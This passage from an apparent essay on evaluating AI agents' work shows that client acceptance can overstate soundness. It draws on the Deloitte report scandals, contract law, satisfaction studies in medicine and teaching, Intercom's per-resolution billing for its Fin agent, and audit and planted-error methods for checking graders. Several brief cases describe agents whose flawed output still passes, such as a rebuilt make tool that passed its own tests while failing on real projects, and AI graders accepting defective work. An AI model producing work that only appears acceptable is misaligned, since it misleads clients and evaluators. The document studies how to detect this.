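Deloitte has faced similar complaints elsewhere. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Nino Paoli, 2025) describes a healthcare report for a Canadian provincial government that cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. The report cost $1.6 million, according to *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026). Brake also found that Deloitte had helped the government write its response to his newspaper's investigation.

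The government of Western Australia paid Deloitte A$166,000 to study the costs and benefits of merging three universities. According to *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026), critics found invented references in October 2026, starting with a post on Reddit. Deloitte called them minor errors, and the government told the firm to fix and reissue the report. Guardian Australia then found wrong sums in the appendix, including a total of A$399 million for two costs that add up to A$659 million. Unlike a false citation, this error was visible to anyone who added the two numbers. The government wrote to Deloitte to speed up a refund, although it had been told that the errors did not affect the findings.

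These cases are weak evidence about AI agents, because a human firm delivered each report and used AI, at most, as a tool. They also can't show how often clients accept faulty work, since they became news only because someone found the faults. They are better evidence of how clients inspect a long report. In all three cases, the errors were exposed by outsiders, who could read the reports because they were public. A market analysis that an agent writes for a private company may have only a handful of readers.

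### Contracts that depend on satisfaction

Some contracts require payment only if the client is satisfied. A client could abuse such a clause by refusing good work, so courts have to decide whose satisfaction counts. Section 228 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law, recommends asking whether a reasonable person in the client's position would be satisfied, when that is practicable. If the contract clearly makes the client's own opinion decisive, or the work is a matter of personal taste, the client's dissatisfaction usually only has to be honest.

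Two court cases show the difference. In Gibson v. Cranage (1878), a man ordered an enlarged portrait of his late daughter on the understanding that he would pay only if he liked it. He didn't like it, and the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that he owed nothing. In Morin v. Baystone (1983), General Motors rejected a factory's aluminium walls because the finish looked uneven in bright sunlight from a sharp angle. The contract gave the owner the final say on artistic effect. But these were ordinary factory walls, so a federal appeals court applied the reasonable-person standard and ruled that the builder should be paid.

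The Remote Labor Index's "reasonable client" standard resembles the one in the factory case. It suits a floor plan better than a logo, because clients may honestly differ over whether they like a logo.

Both standards deal with clients who refuse work. They help keep s high in the acceptance rate formula by making it harder to reject sound work. They don't affect f, because Anna, the condo seller whose tax memo left out a deadline, would be satisfied with the memo, and so would a reasonable person who knew no more about tax than she did.

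### Taking back an acceptance

Other rules deal with faulty work that a client has already accepted. For goods, the main US rules are in Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which almost every state has adopted. Suppose a bakery buys an oven.

1. **Acceptance (section 2-606).** The bakery accepts the oven if it has had a reasonable chance to inspect it and then says it will keep it, or fails to reject it in time. Treating the oven as its own, for example by reselling it, also counts.
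2. **Consequences (section 2-607).** The bakery must now pay the agreed price and can no longer reject the oven. It can still claim compensation for a fault, but must notify the seller within a reasonable time of when it found the fault or should have found it. The bakery also has to prove that the fault breached the contract.
3. **Revocation (section 2-608).** The bakery can take back its acceptance if the fault substantially reduces the oven's value to the bakery. It must also have had a good reason for accepting the oven, for example that the fault was hard to discover, that the seller gave assurances, or that the bakery reasonably expected a repair that never came. It has to act within a reasonable time and before the oven's condition changes substantially for other reasons.

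A thermostat that fails only after six hours of baking could meet these conditions, while a dent in the door that the baker saw on delivery probably wouldn't. Value "to the bakery" matters because a fault that hardly affects a home cook might ruin a business that bakes all night.

Acceptance is harder to undo under US federal purchasing rules. Clause 52.246-2 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which covers supplies bought at a fixed price, makes acceptance conclusive except in cases of latent defects, fraud or gross mistakes amounting to fraud, or where the contract provides otherwise. If an exception applies, the government can demand correction, replacement or partial repayment.

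Most agent deliverables are closer to services than to goods. A consultant may hand over a file, but the client is paying mainly for the research and advice in it. When a contract combines goods and services, most US courts apply the UCC only if the goods are the contract's main purpose. Otherwise general contract law applies, and a client who paid for defective advice can often still seek compensation, depending on the contract. The government's clause for commercial purchases, reproduced in SamSearch's *Contract Terms and Conditions*, explicitly covers services.

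| Rule | Covers | What the client can do about a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement, section 228 | Contracts in general | Refuse work that would not satisfy a reasonable person, or in some cases the client |
| UCC 2-608 | Goods | Take back acceptance if the fault was hard to find and substantially reduces the value |
| FAR 52.246-2 | Supplies at a fixed price | After acceptance, demand a remedy for latent defects, fraud or gross mistakes amounting to fraud |
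| FAR 52.212-4 | Commercial goods and services | Demand repair, replacement or repeated work, or seek a lower price if that can't fix the fault |

Contracts can also set their own periods for complaints. *The Magic Keys*, an article on US government contracts, quotes an older defence clause that let the government demand corrections for six months after it accepted the last delivery. In South Australia, the Housing Safety Authority's *Standard Goods and Services Agreement with Special Conditions* transfers ownership of goods when the government accepts them. If the goods prove faulty during the warranty period, the government can still demand a replacement or refund.

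### Applying the rules to the report

Deloitte's contract was Australian, so the US rules can only illustrate how a dispute like this might go. The first issue would be whether the invented sources were latent defects. Deloitte could point out that the department had inspected the footnotes, and that a quick search would have shown that the books didn't exist. The department could answer that it had hired experts so it wouldn't have to redo their research. The false references also looked genuine, with a real professor's name and a real publisher.

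A reasonable inspection might include looking up a few books, and perhaps reading a court order that the report quotes. It would be less likely to include reading Carney's article to check whether it supported a point about software. Under FAR 52.246-2, the department might therefore have a remedy for some errors but not others.

Under the UCC's test for revocation, the department would also have to show that the errors substantially reduced the report's value. It publicly insisted that the substance and recommendations stood, which would count against it, but its private warning about credibility would help. The department would have little trouble showing that it complained promptly, because it phoned Deloitte on the day it received the journalist's first email and asked for an answer by the close of business.

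The outcome looks most like the remedy for services in the last row of the table, except that the department got both a correction and money back. The refund was just the final instalment, so it does not measure how much the errors reduced the report's value. If the department had already paid 95% of the price by July, it would have recovered only 5% by the same argument.

The consequences also went beyond this contract. By December 2025, the government was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

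### Why benchmark verdicts stay fixed

In commerce, acceptance is provisional, at least for faults that the client could not reasonably have found, whereas a benchmark usually records it once. Fable 5 scored 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, with 38 of 240 projects accepted. If real clients had bought those 38 deliverables and five had later demanded refunds because of hidden faults, the share of projects still accepted would be 33 of 240, or 13.75%.

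The published score can't fall in this way, because nobody uses the deliverables. Waiting a few months before publishing it would not help by itself, since the files would still go unused.

Provisional acceptance also has limits in commerce. Under most of these rules, a client gets a remedy only after someone discovers the fault, and the client usually has to prove it. If Rudge had not known Crawford's work, the department might still be relying on the July version. Anna has legal rights against a bad adviser too, but she can't use them if she never learns about the deadline.

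Outside scrutiny worked in the Deloitte case, so benchmark designers could publish accepted deliverables and invite outsiders to report faults. A tax adviser or an architect might find in minutes what the graders had missed, and the designers could then correct the score. This would be harder for projects that contain private information. Future models could also train on the published files, so designers might have to retire a project from the test before publishing its files.

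## Satisfaction and results in medicine, teaching and customer support

Medicine and teaching offer better evidence than the Deloitte cases on how well satisfaction matches results, because researchers in both fields have measured satisfaction and results separately for thousands of people. In customer support, a newer case, some businesses already pay for an AI agent's work according to whether the customer seems satisfied.

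### Patients who think well of their doctors

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) studied 51,946 US adults who had visited a doctor in the previous year. Four survey questions asked how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. A fifth asked them to rate their health care overall from 0 to 10. The researchers sorted the patients into four groups by satisfaction and compared their health care spending and hospital use over the following year. They also compared deaths among 36,428 of the patients over an average of 3.9 years.

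| Outcome | Most satisfied group compared with least satisfied | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of an emergency visit | 8% lower | 16% lower to no difference |
| Odds of a hospital admission | 12% higher | 2% to 23% higher |
| Total spending | 8.8% higher | 1.6% to 16.6% higher |
| Spending on prescription drugs | 9.1% higher | 2.3% to 16.4% higher |
| Risk of death | 26% higher | 5% to 53% higher |

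About one patient in 100 died each year, so a 26% higher risk amounts to two or three more deaths per 1,000 patients a year.

Fenton and colleagues suggest unnecessary treatment as one explanation. Patients often ask for tests or drugs that would do them little good, and doctors frequently agree. The patients leave more satisfied, but the care can still harm them. Fenton and colleagues also cite evidence that doctors whose pay depends more on satisfaction are more likely to order advanced scans for acute low back pain. Training a model on approval creates much the same incentive.

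Fenton and colleagues adjusted for age, income, smoking, self-rated health, eight chronic diseases and the previous year's medical care, among other things. When they also left out patients who had both poor self-rated health and three or more of the diseases, the gap in deaths grew to 44% (10% to 88%). It should have shrunk if the explanation were that severely ill people rely more on their doctors, may like them better for it, and die sooner. The most satisfied patients also had better average health scores than the least satisfied. In later data from the same national survey, *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* found that better health and higher spending were both associated with higher satisfaction.

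That answers the simplest version of the objection, but the eight diseases did not include cancer. A patient with cancer who valued her oncologist could have stayed in the analysis after the exclusions, and the other health measures might have reflected only part of her risk. In *Satisfied to Death*, a letter to the same journal, Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012) suggested several methodological reasons why higher patient ratings might go with more deaths. The study is therefore weak evidence that pleasing patients harms them, but better evidence that high satisfaction doesn't guarantee a good result, since the most satisfied patients did not live longer.

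Other research links patient satisfaction to good care. *Elements of patient satisfaction* (2022), a review, reports that patients who were satisfied with their hospital care and discharge planning were less likely to be readmitted within 30 days. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* (2019) describes research on major operations such as heart bypasses and hip replacements. It found that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, paid $2,698 less per patient over 30 days at hospitals with higher satisfaction ratings, mainly because patients received less aftercare and were readmitted less often.

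Satisfaction and results also improved together in *The efficacy and safety of fast track surgery* (2021), a meta-analysis of care designed to speed recovery from hip fracture operations. Of the 930 patients who received this care, 903 (97%) were satisfied, compared with 740 of the 908 (81%) who received standard care. The fast-track patients also got out of bed sooner, and their hospital stays cost less.

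These findings don't necessarily contradict Fenton's, because they concern different things. Patients know whether they can stand up, and whether anyone explained what to do at home. Good discharge planning probably reduces readmissions directly, so patients who are satisfied with it should be readmitted less often. Fenton's survey mostly covered whether doctors communicated well, which patients can also judge. But a doctor who communicates well can still prescribe a drug the patient doesn't need, and the patient may be unable to tell, like the lay readers who trusted inaccurate medical answers.

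### Students who rate their teachers

Students usually rate a course when it ends, before they have had to use much of what it taught. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) compared such ratings with how students did later, using records of 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy.

The academy suits this question unusually well. It assigns students to professors at random in compulsory courses, so strong students can't choose popular professors. Everyone taking introductory calculus has the same syllabus and exams, and the professors divide the marking so that one person grades a given question for all students. The students must then take further mathematics and engineering courses, whether or not they liked calculus.

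Professors whose students did well in introductory calculus tended to get higher student ratings (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.36), but those whose students did well in later courses tended to get lower ratings (−0.31). The professor ranked last for results in later courses was sixth in student ratings and seventh for results in the introductory course.

Carrell and West suggest that some professors taught closely to the exam, which all the professors had seen in advance, while others gave students a broader understanding that helped them later. Carrell and West had no direct evidence of how anyone taught. The effects were also small. A calculus professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' scores by only about 5% of a standard deviation, in the introductory course or in later ones. But on each of the six rating questions they report, higher scores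 went with worse later results, and three of those links were statistically significant at the 5% level.

Students can also misjudge a class they have just taken. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019), 149 physics students at Harvard each attended one polished lecture and one class in which they first tried to solve the problems in small groups. Both classes used the same handouts and solutions. At the end of each class, students reported how much they felt they had learned and then took a 12-question test.

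After the group-work class, students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. Most of the 17 students interviewed had found this class disjointed, and many had felt frustrated or confused. In either kind of class, students who thought the instructor was effective also felt they had learned more. Students apparently took a smooth explanation as a sign that they had learned, and customers can similarly take a polished report as a sign of careful work.

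Among students who knew more physics beforehand, the feeling of having learned matched test results somewhat better. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (2024) found that medical students, who were further along in their education, felt they learned more in active classes than in lectures. The researchers thought these students might be better judges of their own learning, but the subject matter also differed. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* (2021) found a pattern similar to the Harvard result, with 67.5% of students in active classes feeling they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in lecture-based classes.

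### Nearly a hundred studies of student ratings

A larger body of research compares sections of the same course that take the same exam. If students can recognise good teaching, the sections that rate their instructor highly should score higher. Cohen (1981), in *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement*, reviewed studies of 68 courses and found an average correlation of 0.43 between ratings and achievement, which he considered strong support for student ratings.

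In *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) reanalysed Cohen's data and compiled their own set of 97 such studies. Many of the studies had fewer than ten sections, and the small ones tended to have the highest correlations. A correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant with ten sections, but only 0.20 with 100. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will mostly have large correlations.

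| Studies | Average correlation | After correcting for small studies |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's review | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| All 97 studies | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| The 34 that allowed for students' earlier ability or knowledge | 0.16 | −0.06 |

A correlation of 0.12 means that ratings account for about 1.4% of the variation in exam results between sections. The last figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.17 to 0.07. Uttl and colleagues concluded that institutions focused on learning may want to stop using ratings to measure how well staff teach. Gilbert and Gilbert (2025) reached a similar conclusion in an observational study, *Student evaluations of teaching do not reflect student learning*.

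Defenders of student ratings reply that carefully developed questionnaires are more valid than typical ones, so an average over all questionnaires may understate how valid the best ones are. This is reasonable, but it applies only to institutions that use the carefully developed questionnaires.

A better defence of student ratings is that class averages are noisy. Classes at the Air Force Academy averaged 20 students, and at that size chance differences between students move the class average by about 0.22 standard deviations (1/√20). The calculus professors there moved it by only about 0.05. Even a rating that captured a professor's effect perfectly would correlate at only about 0.23 with the class's results. Correlations would be higher where instructors differ more. So a low correlation doesn't prove that students can't recognise good teaching, although it still makes ratings a poor guide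 to which students learned most.

Cohen also found that ratings correlated more strongly with achievement when students knew their final grades before they rated the instructor. The grades may have shown students how much they had learned, but students may also have been rewarding instructors for good grades. Either would raise the correlation.

### Paying per resolved conversation

The software company Intercom sells businesses an AI agent called Fin that answers their customers' questions. Intercom's *Fin pricing* lists a price of $0.99 for each successful outcome, the simplest of which is a "resolution". The business pays, but whether a conversation counts as resolved depends on what its customer does.

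*Fin AI Agent outcomes*, an Intercom help page by Sher, describes two kinds of resolution. In a confirmed resolution, the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. Intercom treats 24 hours of silence as leaving. According to the page, a frustrated customer who just leaves counts as an assumed resolution, and the business pays for it. Upwork similarly counts silence as success after 14 days.

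Intercom doesn't charge if the customer asks for a person, if Fin detects frustration and hands the conversation over, or if the customer never answers a clarifying question. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom takes the resolution off the bill, even in a later billing period. The customer's acceptance is therefore provisional, unlike most benchmark verdicts.

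Other rules favor Intercom more. In one set-up, Fin asks for details when a customer asks to speak to a person. According to Sher, if the customer then stops replying, the conversation still counts as resolved. On the phone, Intercom counts a resolution if the caller has received at least one answer and the call then ends for any reason, which seems to include a dropped connection.

Suppose 100 customers of an online shop contact Fin. The table follows each group under the rules for chat and email.

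| What happens | Customers | Billed at first | Return to the same conversation | Still billed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the right answer and leaves satisfied | 45 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Gets no useful answer and gives up | 15 | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Believes a wrong answer and leaves | 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Asks for a person | 30 | 0 | – | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **70** | **5** | **65** |

The shop pays $64.35 and sees a 65% resolution rate, but Fin helped only 45 customers, so the shop pays $1.43 for each customer helped. About 31% of the billed resolutions are false acceptances.

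Charging only for confirmed resolutions would fix part of the problem. If 20 of the satisfied customers and four of the misled ones said thanks, the shop would pay for 24 conversations, including four (17%) with wrong answers. It would not pay for customers who gave up, but it would still pay for those four misled customers because they believe that Fin helped them. Intercom would also earn nothing from 25 customers it helped, so it would presumably charge more for each confirmed resolution.

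### How often resolved customers come back

Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) reported an average resolution rate of 67% and announced that businesses would pay for some planned handoffs to staff. Intercom accepts in *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* that a technically resolved conversation can still be a poor experience. There seem to be no independent figures on how many customers whose conversations were counted as resolved had to seek help again.

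In August 2026, a user of Intercom's forum asked, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (evidueMaker, 2026). The user pointed out that a resolution is deducted from the bill only if the customer returns to the same conversation. A customer who emails or phones three days later starts a new one, so the earlier resolution is still billed. The user disclosed an interest in building a product to check for this. By late November, nobody in the discussion had reported a measured rate of such returns.

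One participant who audited a business with about 2,000 conversations a month typically found only a handful that Fin had counted as resolved while the customer was still struggling. Usually Fin's answer had been good, but the customer had not followed it or had not liked it. *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* reports on another business, where Fin took part in 40 conversations and marked 16 of them (40%) as resolved. A user checked those 16 and found that Fin had not solved nine, which leaves seven resolved conversations, or 17.5% of the 40.

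The two accounts differ widely, and neither is a representative sample. Businesses whose customers ask simple questions will have fewer bad resolutions, and people with a billing complaint are more likely to post. Staff actions may also explain some of the difference. In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, bosbeest complained in 2025 that Intercom had billed for a resolution even though staff had corrected the wrong answer before the customer could ask for a person.

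Counting returning customers would also miss some failures. A participant in evidueMaker's discussion noted that when Fin says a refund is on its way, the customer can leave happy even if the payment system never issued it. Only the payment records can show that day whether the refund was issued.

### When satisfaction follows results

Satisfaction is most likely to match results when the client sees the outcome soon, can tell what caused it, and can compare it with another result. The table applies these conditions to some of the work described so far.

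| Work | When the client sees the outcome | Can the client tell what caused it? | Can the client compare results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting a password | Within a minute | Yes | Yes, with the failed login |
| Hip fracture care | Partly within days | Partly | Rarely |
| Introductory calculus | Partly in later courses | Hardly | Rarely |
| A prescribed drug | Sometimes never | Often not | Rarely |
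| Anna's tax memo | Possibly years later | Yes, if a tax bill arrives | Not without a second adviser |

A client who sees the outcome also needs to know what caused it to judge the work. A student who struggles in an engineering course may blame the engineering professor rather than the person who taught calculus two years earlier. Misplaced blame can also make good work look bad, as with the support customers who didn't follow Fin's correct instructions.

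Raters have to compare results. The Harvard students had experienced both kinds of class, but when they rated them they could compare only how the classes felt. When the researchers later showed the 17 interviewees the test results, 14 said that seeing them would change how they studied. Deslauriers and colleagues therefore recommend giving students a test as early as possible, so they can see what they have learned.

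These conditions fit the studies, but nobody has tested them by changing one at a time. Customer support would be a good place to start, because a business could ask half its customers about Fin's answer immediately and the other half a week later. A customer waiting for a refund could at first say only whether Fin was clear and polite, but a week later could check a bank statement. The delay would need to be much longer for Anna's tax memo.

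## Correcting an acceptance rate by auditing accepted work

Anna may have to wait years to learn whether her tax memo was right, but a second tax adviser could check it in an afternoon. An evaluator can use the same kind of check on a larger scale by letting clients, or graders standing in for them, decide what to accept, then having specialists inspect a random sample of the accepted work to estimate what share of it is sound.

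### The procedure

1. **Record acceptance.** Clients or graders accept or refuse every deliverable as usual.
2. **Draw a sample.** The evaluator picks accepted deliverables at random, separately for each agent. Picking the suspicious ones would turn up more faults but wouldn't show how common faults are.
3. **Inspect the work.** Specialists get the brief, the input files and as much time as they need to redo calculations and open sources.
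4. **Classify the defects.** A critical defect could cause serious loss or harm. A major one would have led the client to refuse the work if they had known about it, and a minor one would not. Any critical or major defect makes a deliverable unsound.
5. **Report both rates.** The evaluator publishes the acceptance rate next to the share of all projects that were both accepted and sound, and lists critical defects separately.

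The specialists shouldn't know which agent did the work or whether the client accepted it. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on auditing labels assigned by AI, also recommends that auditors not know the outcome under study. To hide the client's decision, the audit has to include some rejected deliverables, which also help estimate how much good work clients turn down.

### Two agents change places

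Suppose agents A and B attempt the same 400 projects, and specialists audit 120 accepted deliverables from each.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 240 (60%) | 280 (70%) |
| Unsound, out of 120 audited | 30 (25%) | 60 (50%) |
| Estimated sound among all accepted | 180 | 140 |
| Accepted and sound, share of 400 | 45% | 35% |

B leads by 10 points on acceptance and trails by 10 points on work that is accepted and sound.

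The audit covers only a sample, so the second difference is uncertain. The standard error of a share p in a sample of n is √(p(1 − p)/n). Multiplying by the acceptance rate converts it to a share of all projects:

A: 0.60 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 120) ≈ 2.4 points

B: 0.70 × √(0.50 × 0.50 / 120) ≈ 3.2 points

The standard error of the difference is √(2.4² + 3.2²), or about 4 points. The 95% interval is therefore 10 ± 1.96 × 4, or roughly 2 to 18 points.

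This calculation treats the 400 projects as fixed, so the acceptance rates have no sampling error. The interval is slightly too wide because it doesn't account for the specialists having reviewed about half of the accepted work. Accounting for this narrows it to about 4 to 16. If the evaluator wants to predict results on new projects of the same kind, the acceptance rates are uncertain too, and the interval widens to about 1 to 19.

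A's 45% also leaves out sound work that clients rejected. Suppose the specialists audit 40 of A's 160 rejected deliverables and find 4 sound. That suggests 16 of the 160 are sound, or 4% of the 400 projects, which raises the estimate of A's sound work to 49%. With only 40 audited, the number of rejected deliverables that are sound could be from about 6 to 37.

The audit also gives estimates of s and f, the acceptance rates for sound and unsound work. A's clients accepted 180 of an estimated 196 sound deliverables (s = 92%) and 60 of 204 unsound ones (f = 29%).

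### Which correction to use

In this design, which statisticians call two-phase sampling, every item gets a cheap measurement and a subsample also gets an expensive one. According to *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026), Tenenbein worked out in 1970 how to choose the two sample sizes, given the measurement costs and the precision required. Begg and Greenes showed in 1983 that the analysis must allow for how the first measurement influenced which items were checked, or the estimate will suffer from verification bias. In A's audit, specialists found 94 of 160 deliverables sound, but reporting 59% as the overall rate would be wrong because the audit covered half of the accepted work and only a quarter of the rejected work.

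Sometimes an evaluator has a new acceptance rate but no audit of the new work. If an earlier study measured s and f, the evaluator can solve the acceptance formula for c, the share of sound work:

c = (A − f) / (s − f)

Here A is the acceptance rate. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) described this formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, for medical tests. For agent A, it gives (0.60 − 0.29) / (0.92 − 0.29), or 49%. It must give this result because s and f came from the same audit.

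The correction can be very imprecise. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The test detected 94.1% of infections and was negative for 96.9% of uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the study that validated the test included only 32 uninfected people. An acceptance study would have the same problem if it included few deliverables known to be unsound.

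Borrowing s and f from another agent is riskier still. With A's values, the formula gives 65% as the share of B's work that is sound, well above A's 49%. But B's audit found only 35% of its projects both accepted and sound, so the share could reach 65% only if all 120 of its rejected deliverables were sound too. A's values are wrong for B because B's faults are harder for clients to see.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal like this in real data. The gap between an automated judge's s and f was 0.09 on one model's biology answers and 0.38 on another's. In one comparison that used the same correction across models, the estimate favored the wrong model with high confidence.

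When specialists can audit a random sample of the work being scored, prediction-powered inference is usually better. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) starts with the average of the clients' verdicts and subtracts their average error in the audited sample. For A, clients wrongly accepted 15% of all projects and wrongly rejected 4%, so the estimate is 60 − 15 + 4 = 49%. The method needs no assumption about why clients make mistakes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the random sample is large.

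*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the checked work contains a different proportion of sound deliverables from the work being scored, the Rogan–Gladen correction still works if s and f stay the same, while prediction-powered inference can become biased. For comparing agents, a separate random audit of each is safer, because s and f will often differ between agents.

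### What an audit costs and what it misses

GDPval's specialists needed 109 minutes for a first comparison. At that rate, the 280 audits in the example would take one person about 509 hours, or nearly 13 working weeks. Smaller audits take less time, but their estimates soon become too imprecise. With s at 90% and f at 30%, close to the values for A, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 checked items to get an interval less than 10 points wide.

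Specialists also disagree, as they did in GDPval, so one opinion per deliverable may not be enough. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) describes a design in which two people judge each audited item and an adjudicator settles a random subset. The evaluator then uses the adjudicated cases to correct the rest.

If specialists miss faults, the audit will overstate how much work is sound. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to the human checkers. Suppose the specialists pass 20% of the unsound deliverables they inspect and never fault a sound one. The share of A's accepted work that is actually sound is then (0.75 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 69%. A's rate of accepted and sound work drops from 45% to 41%, and B's from 35% to 26%.

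Auditors can also report faults that aren't there. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), which had agents rebuild standard command-line programs, an auditor of the search tool grep flagged a correct feature as a fault. The feature was then changed, and the next auditor found the mistake by rereading the manual. A second specialist should therefore confirm a major defect before it counts against an agent.

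An audit can easily miss rare, severe defects. If 2 of A's 240 accepted deliverables had a critical defect, an audit of 120 would miss both about a quarter of the time. If specialists found no critical defects in 120 deliverables, the rate in similar future work could still be as high as 2.5%. An evaluator can audit a larger share of the projects where an error would be most expensive, such as tax filings, and give each of those projects less weight when calculating the overall rate.

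Some faults appear only when someone uses the work. The same study describes a rebuild of `make`, a tool that assembles programs from their source code. The new version passed its own tests and more than 20 rounds of audit, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple program. Trying it on a real project would probably have helped more than more reading.

### Evaluations that have tried it

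The Remote Labor Index's launch audit covered every acceptance, so it needed no sampling. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) comes closer to the sampling procedure. It tests whether data-analysis agents hold back when a planned calculation would be invalid. Experts who did not know the benchmark's verdicts audited 60 cases. The researchers had sampled 40 of these by problem type and verdict, and they reweighted those 40 to represent the full set.

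In 32 of those 40 cases, the agent had gone wrong while working. The experts found that 17 of these 32 final reports drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended a disqualified action. The other 15 left out the invalid result or used an acceptable substitute. Grading the process alone would have failed many usable reports. Three AI judges agreed only moderately with the experts, so the paper relies on the experts' estimates.

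*FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of physics research, looked for wrongful rejections. The task writers examined failed runs by GPT-6 Astra and explained each failure, and reviewers checked their explanations. They found that 9 of 168 runs had been wrongly marked as failures.

Besides the 30 merged performance fixes described earlier, Qi and colleagues reran 23 rejected ones and found that the claimed improvement held in 6. But they chose merged fixes that were practical to run and judged them by a stricter rule than they used for the rejected ones, so the results can't simply be weighted by the merge rate to estimate how many fixes work overall.

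None of these evaluations combined purchases by real clients with random audits of both accepted and rejected work.

### Waiting before the final count

An evaluator can also delay the final count and exclude from it any accepted work that has since proved faulty. This can catch faults like the one in make, provided someone uses the deliverable before then.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that half of the first fixes made within 30 days of a merge came in the first week. Someone also has to check what each fix corrected. A later fix changed one of the same files for 22.9% of the agents' merged requests, but review confirmed that it corrected the original work for only about a fifth of those requests. An evaluator who counted every later fix would blame agents for many faults they didn't cause.

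Waiting a month suits code that people run every day, but not advice like Anna's memo.

### Planting errors to test the graders

An evaluator can measure f directly by planting errors. For example, they could take a version of Anna's memo that mentions the deadline, delete that sentence, and show each version to a different group of clients. The acceptance rates for the original and edited versions would estimate s and f for this fault.

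Deletions are a good choice because they are harder to spot than inserted mistakes. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. AI models found the first set of errors too easily, so the researchers removed text to make the test harder.

Recent experiments have mostly tested automated graders, with some poor results:

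- In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), two AI verifiers accepted all 6 sound reports on computer networks and all 24 copies with a planted defect. Their acceptance rate carried no information about these defects.
- *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) planted seven errors in copies of one project, including a headline that contradicted the finding. Only fabricated data lowered the AI graders' marks substantially.
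- For *Veritas* (2026), researchers removed one piece from the correct solution to each of 106 coding tasks. The official tests still gave full marks on 36 of them.

A grader who rejected everything would catch every planted error, so a test of graders needs sound work too. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) used 69 sound changes to scientific code alongside the defective ones. The AI reviewers caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the sound changes. The three models that caught the most defects also rejected the most sound changes.

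Planted errors can also be easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that answers questions from a database and withholds doubtful answers. Its AI-based checks stopped 70% to 91% of the planted errors, depending on the type, not counting answers it would have withheld anyway. But the system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced by itself. Planted errors are still useful for finding weak graders, but an f measured with them will probably be too low for real faults.

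### A veto for critical errors

A grading veto prevents strengths elsewhere from making up for a critical error. In *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional work, a deliverable that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero, while one that meets them all scores at least 0.40 out of 1. The reasoning is that a financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm even if it is well written up. DeliverBench's fatal failures work similarly.

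In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) had former consultants score reports from 0 to 3 on five criteria, including data integrity and format. To be accepted, a report must have no zeros, average at least 2.5, and pass at least 80% of a separate list of factual checks.

| Agent | Reports with a zero | Score without veto | Score with veto | Accepted |
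|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 10.0% | 61.5 | 61.4 | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.0% | 57.2 | 52.6 | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.4% | 50.2 | 38.5 | 12.9% |

The veto lowers Claude's overall score by almost 12 points, but it can't change any agent's acceptance rate, because even a report with one zero and four perfect marks averages 12/5, or 2.4, which is below the 2.5 threshold. If the threshold were 2.0, the veto would matter, because without it that report could be accepted despite fabricated data.

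A veto also depends on someone finding the critical error, such as the missing deadline in Anna's memo.
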